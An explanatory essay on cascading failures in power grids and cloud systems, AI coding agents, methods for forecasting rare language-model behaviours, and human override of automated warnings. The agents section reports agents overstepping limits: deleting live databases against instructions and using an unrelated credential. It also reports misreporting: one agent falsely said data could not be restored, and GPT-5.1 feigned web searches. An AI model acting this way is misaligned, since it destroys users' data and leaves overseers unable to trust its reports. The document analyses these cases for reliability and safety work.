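The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had never recorded a blackout of this kind in Europe. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the 49-member investigating panel, though one member came from the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the sequence of events.

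Voltage in Spain had varied unusually since about 10:30 that morning. Later, power and voltage on the grid began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the swings but also reduced the load on transmission lines. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dropped too low during the swings.

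After 12:32 p.m. the voltage rose quickly, and the generators began to disconnect:

- **12:32:00–12:32:57:** Small wind and solar plants producing at least 208 MW disconnected, for reasons that investigators had not established when they published their first report (as Enlit World notes).
- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of wind and solar power.
- **12:33:16:** Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW.
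- **12:33:17:** Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing another 928 MW.
- **12:33:19:** The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
- **12:33:23:** The direct-current link to France stopped too, and the grid collapsed (according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*).

Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power until they disconnected. Losing their output also reduced the load on some transmission lines, which then produced more reactive power. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further and caused other generators to disconnect to prevent damage.

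Spain and Portugal had automatic equipment to shed load when frequency fell too low, and it worked. But cutting off customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding could not stop this blackout, though it could have prevented the North American one. The designers had planned for a shortage of power, and the panel recommended that operators update such equipment to handle rapid changes in voltage as well.

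Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Operators restored the Portuguese grid after about 12 hours and the Spanish grid after almost 16.

### Fixed settings and manual switches

Spanish rules made it hard for renewable plants to help regulate voltage. An operating procedure called P.O. 7.4 gave that task to conventional power stations, while renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, keeping their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. For example, a solar plant that has to absorb 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output absorbs 20 units at 100 MW. If its owner cuts output to 50 MW because the price has fallen, it absorbs only 10, whether the voltage is high or low. Because absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, a sudden cut in output can raise the voltage when it is already dangerously high.

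Conventional stations had to adjust their reactive power to match a target at least 75% of the time, but not all of them did this well. The rules did not specify how quickly they should respond, and a station that missed the target paid no penalty.

The grid also had little margin for rising voltage. Spain allowed voltage on its main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so the margin was 5 kV at most. Some disconnected at lower voltages. Modern Power Systems (2025) reports that the main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kV when the transformer there disconnected, because its protection responded to the voltage on its 220 kV side.

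Red Eléctrica's staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators did not have time to decide on and make the remaining connections. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they had requested from generators and the amount they were getting. Spain had too little automation in this respect, because an important part of the response to high voltage was manual while generators disconnected automatically in fractions of a second.

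Red Eléctrica (2025) stressed that it had planned the day assuming all generators would meet their obligations. The operator had an obvious interest in saying so, and the expert panel found weaknesses in its practices, in the power plants and in the regulations. Both the operator and the panel recommended better voltage control by generators. In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved a new version of operating procedure P.O. 7.4 that lets renewable plants regulate voltage.

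Renewable plants contributed to the Iberian collapse through their fixed settings and early disconnections, but the panel considers the remedies already technically feasible. Some commentators blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy, arguing that solar panels lack inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid in step with Europe.

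### Deaths from the loss of power

Official death counts mainly include people whose deaths were obviously linked to a blackout, such as someone poisoned by fumes from an indoor generator. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) reports at least 11 deaths across the whole affected area. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell instead compared deaths in New York City with the number expected without a blackout. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that they estimated about 90 excess deaths in the city alone, an increase of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by 25%. Possible reasons include people climbing stairs because lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

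Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal from the 2025 blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. It estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the following two days, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. The estimate for Portugal was close to zero.

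The Spanish figure is less certain than New York's. An earlier study by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found a similar 147 excess deaths, but with an interval from −35 to 330. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over a full week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, or ordinary variation over the longer period may have hidden the effect.

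The estimates amount to about 11 deaths per million residents in New York and between three and four in Spain. New York's blackout happened in August heat and lasted longer for many people, while the weather in Spain was mild. Losing power also appears to be dangerous for frail people. Among Florida nursing-home residents after Hurricane Irma, those whose homes lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week (*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*).

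### How protection spreads a failure

Each protective device protects only its own equipment. A relay disconnects a line before the line is damaged, and a generator's controls do the same for the generator. In 2003 the relays operated according to their settings, but the task force found that nobody had coordinated, or intended to coordinate, the settings for lines, generators and load-shedding to limit a cascade. The 2025 Spanish blackout is a less clear example, because many protection settings did not comply with the rules. Even compliant settings, however, could have disconnected generators just when the grid needed them to absorb reactive power.

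A simple model shows why such a grid can seem safe for years. Suppose each disconnection causes *m* further disconnections on average. If *m* is below 1, a single disconnection leads to an expected total of

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*).

If each failure causes *m* further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *m*) failures, counting the first. The total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *m* is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until no equipment is left to fail or the grid breaks apart. The formula resembles the one for the selling program in the 2010 flash crash. In a grid, *m* rises as lines become more heavily loaded or voltage approaches a limit. The N-1 criterion aims to keep *m* near zero for the first failure, so meeting it may not indicate what a third failure would do.

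More tolerant protective devices would disconnect equipment less often but leave it at greater risk of damage. A large generator or transformer can take months to replace, whereas operators restored most of Spain's supply within a day because the equipment had survived. Automatic protection may therefore reduce the expected loss even though it sometimes spreads a blackout. A better design would keep equipment connected for as long as is safe and coordinate the devices' settings across the grid.

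Owners have little reason to do this on their own. A power company that disconnects too early loses a few hours of sales, while one that waits too long may lose a generator. Other people bear most of the losses from a blackout, so the owner's share, *b* in the inequality used for Boeing, is small.

### Data centres in Virginia

A similar problem appeared among electricity customers on 10 July 2024. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which switch to batteries or generators when the voltage from the grid drops. At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the line. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains what followed.

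Most faults on power lines are temporary, so automatic equipment usually reconnects a line shortly after a fault. The equipment on this line was set to try three times at each end. But the fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six short drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had controls that counted such drops. If three occurred within a minute, the controls switched the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand.

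The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand that left the grid during the event, about 1,260 MW left at that moment and stayed off for hours. The six drops lasted about a third of a second in total. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, none of which lost more than 85 MW. A grid operator could easily have absorbed the loss of any one of them.

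Reconnecting a line and moving computers to backup power after repeated disturbances are both sensible, but nobody had planned for the two together. Grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. With too much power on the grid, the frequency rose to 60.047 cycles per second and the voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level. Neither increase was dangerous, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that supplied reactive power.

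A second such event followed in February 2025. The regional grid operator, PJM, puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave a figure of 1,800 MW (Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*). At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230 kV line led data centres to move much more load, about 3,800 MW, to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts it at roughly 3,000 MW, which would still be twice the size of the 2024 event. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

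NERC had already told grid companies to study how much demand a single fault could remove, and to consider data centres when deciding how often a line should try to reconnect. It then issued a formal recommendation on large customers. Companies had to acknowledge it by 16 September 2025 and respond by 28 January 2026 (Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*), though such recommendations are not binding standards. NERC's review of the 2024 event had left open whether large customers should have to register with it, as power companies do. Registration would let NERC apply mandatory standards to the data centres themselves.

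## AI and automation in running computer systems, 2025 to 2026

Companies that own data centres automate most of the work inside them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and software to other businesses, has far too many machines for its staff to configure by hand. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one of its automatic systems disrupted its Northern Virginia region for over 14 hours and caused problems for Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. AI played no part in the failure, so it is a useful comparison for the cases where an AI agent made the decision.

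### How two programs emptied an address record

A program that wants to use an online service first looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. DynamoDB, the service that failed, is a database on which many of Amazon's other services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records to spread traffic across a changing group of machines.

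A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations. Each takes the latest plan and applies it to one address after another. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied, but it checks only once. On 19 October the following happened:

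1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
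6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the main address lost all its entries.

This was a race condition, like the fault that froze the alarm program in Ohio in 2003. Either a second check just before each change or a clean-up that refused to delete a plan in use would probably have prevented it. *AWS re:Invent 2025* (Howard, 2025), a talk by an engineer on the DynamoDB team, describes a race between three Enactors instead of two and traces the delays to a lock, a marker that lets only one program change a record at a time.

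Deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the three Enactors could apply a later plan, which would normally have replaced the empty record. The spare Enactors therefore gave no protection, and they had also made the failure possible, since a single Enactor could not have conflicted with another. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

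### Why recovery outlasted the repair

Most services did not fully recover until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the repair. The longest delays came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. The leases gradually ran out during the outage, and Amazon does not start new virtual computers on a server without a lease.

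When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the region, but the work took so long that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Suppose such a program can renew 1,000 leases a minute, works on all requests at once and abandons any that take over five minutes. It finishes 2,000 requests in two minutes. With 20,000, every request would need 20 minutes, so the program abandons them all and starts again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. The leases were restored by 5:28.

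New virtual computers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a connection. Another automatic system tested these machines before their connections were ready and wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty. It removed the equipment from service, put it back after the next successful test, and sometimes withdrew the capacity of a whole location. Like the relays in the 2003 blackout, the system followed its rule and left less capacity for everyone else. Engineers switched off the automatic withdrawals at 9:36 a.m.

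Virtual computers that were already running were unaffected, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Amazon's Redshift database around the world could not run queries, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health tests can remove, and to test lease recovery.

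### Agents that deleted data

Amazon's engineers could identify the missing check, but nobody can do this as precisely for an AI agent, because it chooses its next action based on its instructions and whatever it finds while working.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and did not blame the customer. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

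Amazon disputes AI's role in an outage of one of its services in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without intervening. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the service was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The failure affected only a tool for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

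In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a password problem during a routine task. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that also held the backups. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent had a token with full permissions and used an old interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway restored the data and added the delay to the old interface.

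The companies that blame permissions are partly right. People also delete databases, as an engineer at the software company GitLab did by hand in 2017, and three incidents among millions of users do not show that agents do it more often. But permissions only limit the damage a bad decision can do, and how often an agent makes one depends on its judgement. These are separate factors in Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss, and tighter permissions reduce only the chance and size of the harm from a bad decision. An engineer with a password problem would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another credential and use it to delete a volume. Access rules designed for people may rely on that restraint without stating it.

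### Agents as first responders

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to respond to alarms, even at night. Boris Tane, who has started a company to replace this arrangement, argues that AI agents can already do most of the work. He proposes that an agent receive every alarm, investigate it, and repair what it can. The agent would wake an engineer only for a problem it could not solve, and would provide the evidence it had gathered.

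Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes this proposal and expects that some teams will adopt it and that the agents will often succeed. He starts from Ashby's law, a principle of control theory, which implies that the more situations a controller must handle, the more complex it needs to be. An AI agent is complex enough to handle a great many situations, but that complexity also makes it hard for people to predict.

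Hochstein worries about an outage that the agents cannot solve but make worse by trying. The people who take over would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise when it cannot solve a problem. Hochstein doubts this, and cites an OpenAI talk on security incidents that its agents had caused at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He sees the agents' behaviour less as mistakes than as pursuing their goals in ways no colleague would.

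People also make outages worse, as Knight Capital's staff did in 2012 when they removed the working code from seven servers. Whether an agent reduces total downtime depends partly on how long its rare failures last. In an invented example, a company has 100 outages a year, and engineers take an average of 45 minutes to end each one, for a total of 4,500 minutes. An agent ends 90 of them in five minutes each and passes nine to an engineer, who ends each after 50 minutes, for a total of 900 minutes. The agent makes the last outage worse, but the company still has less downtime overall unless that outage lasts more than 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours, which is about four times as long as Amazon's.

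On these numbers, Tane's argument is stronger for an ordinary website. For a hospital or a payment system, though, one 50-hour outage could do much more harm than a hundred short ones. If many companies use the same agent, their worst outages may also happen at the same time.

A company can keep much of the benefit of using an agent by allowing it only actions that are easy to undo, limiting how many it can take in an hour, and giving engineers a switch that stops it immediately. The engineers also need a record of the agent's actions that does not rely on the agent's own reports. Replit's agent gave its user false information about the damage when he needed to know what he could still recover.

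### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. Many people suspected an attack or an AI system out of control. Officials and executives soon said instead that organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the repairs had caused the failures.

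The organisations' own accounts are more limited. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects the explanations of Microsoft and Chase, and the NSA published a short statement.

| Outage | The organisation's own explanation | Who linked it to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | An undetected bug from July, more network traffic and less server capacity; AI agents not involved | Nobody directly |
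| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | A senator's spokesperson and, for recent bank outages in general, the head of Bank of America |
| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence and unnamed sources |

The evidence is best for the NSA outage. The agency's classified internal network failed on 17 November, and it closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that the cause was maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same account. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

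Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown on 18 November whether AI had found the flaw behind this maintenance. It is plausible that it did, because AI models were finding many flaws in old software at the time.

The account of the banks rests more on assertion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, summarises a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress about the patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that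 the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then said on the record that real-time security patching driven by AI was to blame.

Moynihan is well placed to know what happened at his own bank, but urgent defence is also a more flattering explanation than a careless update. Chase has said only that it had a software bug. An FBI official traced the failure to software that Chase had released earlier the same day, but that software was not necessarily a security patch. Some of the trouble elsewhere spread from Chase. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) describes how the failure affected other large banks, whose customers had reported delays in transactions involving Chase.

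Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that AI was responsible for the incidents, though he called them unrelated in the same interview. He cited an unnamed contact in the technology industry who thought that programs which write and repair their own code could overwhelm slower systems. None of the organisations has reported that an AI agent caused its outage, and investigators traced the air traffic ground stop to network equipment.

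ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on 24 November that experts were still divided. Some considered the official account plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said that nobody had fully explained anything. Clayton described the outages as separate events, each associated with maintenance or technical changes. Rushed patching could still be a common cause, because the same pressure can lead organisations to make different mistakes independently.

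That pressure is much better documented than its role in any particular outage. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 consultants to join the 3,000 staff already working on the fixes (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was now deploying fixes instantly instead of testing them as carefully as before. Companies also now install fixes in the middle of the week instead of on weekend nights, when few people are online.

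Suppose a company can test 200 patches a month, and the number arriving each month rises from 170 to 1,400. Testing one month's patches would then take seven months, during which attackers with similar AI tools may find the same flaws. If the company instead tests 200 and installs the other 1,200 untested, and one untested patch in 500 causes an outage, it will have two or three outages a month. This may still be the better choice, because a break-in can do far more damage than a few hours offline. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made this case to Forlini, comparing the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies correct the underlying problems.

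In these cases AI did its task well, but it found flaws faster than people could test the repairs, and that testing had been the protection against bad updates. Companies can automate the testing too, but a model that misses a side effect when writing a repair may miss it again when testing that repair.

### Why a list of conditions does not work for trained models

NATS corrected its flight-plan software by instructing it to stop searching where the route enters British airspace. Amazon could likewise correct its race condition. Engineers can make such corrections because a conventional program consists of explicit steps, which they can compare with a written specification.

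A language model has no such specification. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and none of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "never delete a live database". A developer can write such a rule into the model's instructions, but it is only part of the text that influences the output. Lemkin had given Replit's agent such a rule. A rule outside the model, such as an access system that refuses the deletion, is far more dependable, but somebody has to think of the dangerous action first.

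The model can also act differently on two requests that mean the same to a person. Because models usually generate text partly at random, even an identical request can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Testing a situation once therefore doesn't show that the model will always handle it safely.

When an AI model is updated frequently, its test results soon go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, but none of them specifically measured this tendency. Engineers can inspect which lines have changed in conventional software, whereas retraining a model can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

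### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

If an agent makes no wrongful deletions in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of wrongful deletion could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit by the rule of three). If customers run the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 wrongful deletions daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour, rather than only recording whether the behaviour occurred. They can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A query that produced a harmless answer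 may turn out to have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one.

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, that resemble those the model will receive in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
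5. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in large-scale use, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

If *n* is the number of queries among which one is expected to reach the score *ψ*, the line is

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* come from the fit. The straight line is an assumption, which Jones and colleagues base on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

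In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the others come from extending the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln *p* by a third.

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
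| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

An ordinary test with one answer per query would very probably have missed the behaviour, since even the worst of the 1,000 queries had only a 1% chance of causing it. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that causes it in about one of every eight answers.

The researchers tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries designed to obtain instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results from samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries,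 was too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor made little absolute difference.

In a second experiment, closer to the problem of agents, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that any assistant would choose the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no assistant in the small test had favoured that answer. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions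 may not match what it does in a more open task.

The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the sample, which will often be false because businesses keep finding new uses for agents. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

In importance sampling, testers alter a model to make a rare behaviour common, then correct for the change when estimating how often the original model would produce it. If the original model produces an output with probability *P* and the altered version produces it with probability *Q*, they count each harmful output as *P*/*Q* instead of as 1. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance in the original model and a one-in-ten chance in the altered version. A thousand trials of the altered version will then contain about 100 examples, each counting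 as 0.00001. Dividing their total of 0.001 by 1,000 trials gives the correct rate of one in a million. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center found that importance sampling estimated rare outputs of small language models better than plain sampling. The method works only if the altered version produces the behaviour in all the ways the original model might.

Both methods require somebody to name the behaviour in advance and write a test that recognises it. They can therefore estimate how often an agent will delete a live database, now that agents have done so, but they can't identify a behaviour nobody has thought of. OpenAI described a partial answer in December 2025. Its researchers took real conversations, removed users' identities, had a new model write the next reply and looked for anything wrong. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as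 a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which they had not anticipated. Such an audit can still miss an unforeseen failure that is too rare to occur in the sample.

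## Human override: a missile alarm in 1983 and a mid-air collision in 2002

When tests miss a dangerous fault, the last protection may be a person who notices it and steps in. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly rejected a computer warning that American missiles were on their way. But in 2002 an airline captain overrode a correct instruction from a collision-avoidance device, and 71 people died.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

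Soviet ground radars could detect American warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left perhaps 15 minutes to decide on a response. In 1983 the Soviet Union added a satellite system called Oko to its chain of command to extend the warning to about half an hour. The satellites scanned American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings. A siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the report as highly reliable and soon reported four more missiles.

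No missiles had been launched. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight. It viewed the missile field in Montana at a very shallow angle, which the designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the light reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. High clouds had little air above them to absorb this light. The computer counted another launch each time a new cloud caught the sun.

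The designers had apparently considered reflections in general, because RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter them out had failed. They had not accounted for this particular alignment. The five reported launches had a common cause, although they looked like mounting evidence, since they all came from one satellite looking at one patch of sky. The computer's high reliability rating rested on the same data, so it was not an independent check either.

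Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five. Nobody had put this knowledge into the program. He also distrusted the new satellites. According to Physics Today, the ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this meant little in the first minutes because real warheads would still have been below the horizon.

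Some invented numbers illustrate how much the missile count could affect an officer's judgement. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an American attack on any given night at 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, it is 100 times more likely to be false than real. If one attack in 50 would start with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms show so few, a count of five multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 25, to 2,500 to 1. But an officer who put the nightly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 would get odds of only 2.5 to 1. Some Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack in the autumn of 1983, so they might have read the same evidence very differently.

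Petrov telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm. He later said that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. It also changed the system's hardware and software.

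### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who explained the reflections, disputes the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that alarm. Launch alerts went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could neither stop nor approve a response. Several higher command centres would have assessed the warning. If they had all believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made a later launch order possible. By Podvig's account, Soviet leaders would have ordered the launch itself only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

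Others thought the danger was much greater. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, called the incident the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war, because the Soviet Union expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that a confirmed warning might have persuaded Soviet leaders to strike first.

Podvig's account is the more convincing on procedure, since he has studied the Soviet command system in detail. But we cannot infer from procedures alone how frightened leaders would have responded to a confirmed warning, and Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that one man prevented a war, though much better evidence that a person can recognise an error by using knowledge that was not built into the program.

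### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying freight to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft had a TCAS, a device that exchanges signals with other aircraft and warns the crew of nearby traffic. If a collision still threatens, it tells the crew to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate these instructions so that one climbs and the other descends.

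BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the earlier protections had failed. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Work on the radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. The main telephone lines were also off, and the backup line had a fault. The phone problems distracted him while he tried to arrange the late arrival of a third aircraft.

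| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 50 | Both devices warn their crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The devices order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev begins to descend, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
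| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 22 | The Boeing's device orders a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | The Tupolev's device orders a faster climb |

The Tupolev's copilot said, "It says climb." The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The copilot questioned the decision but did not insist. The controller, who did not know about the devices' instructions, told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

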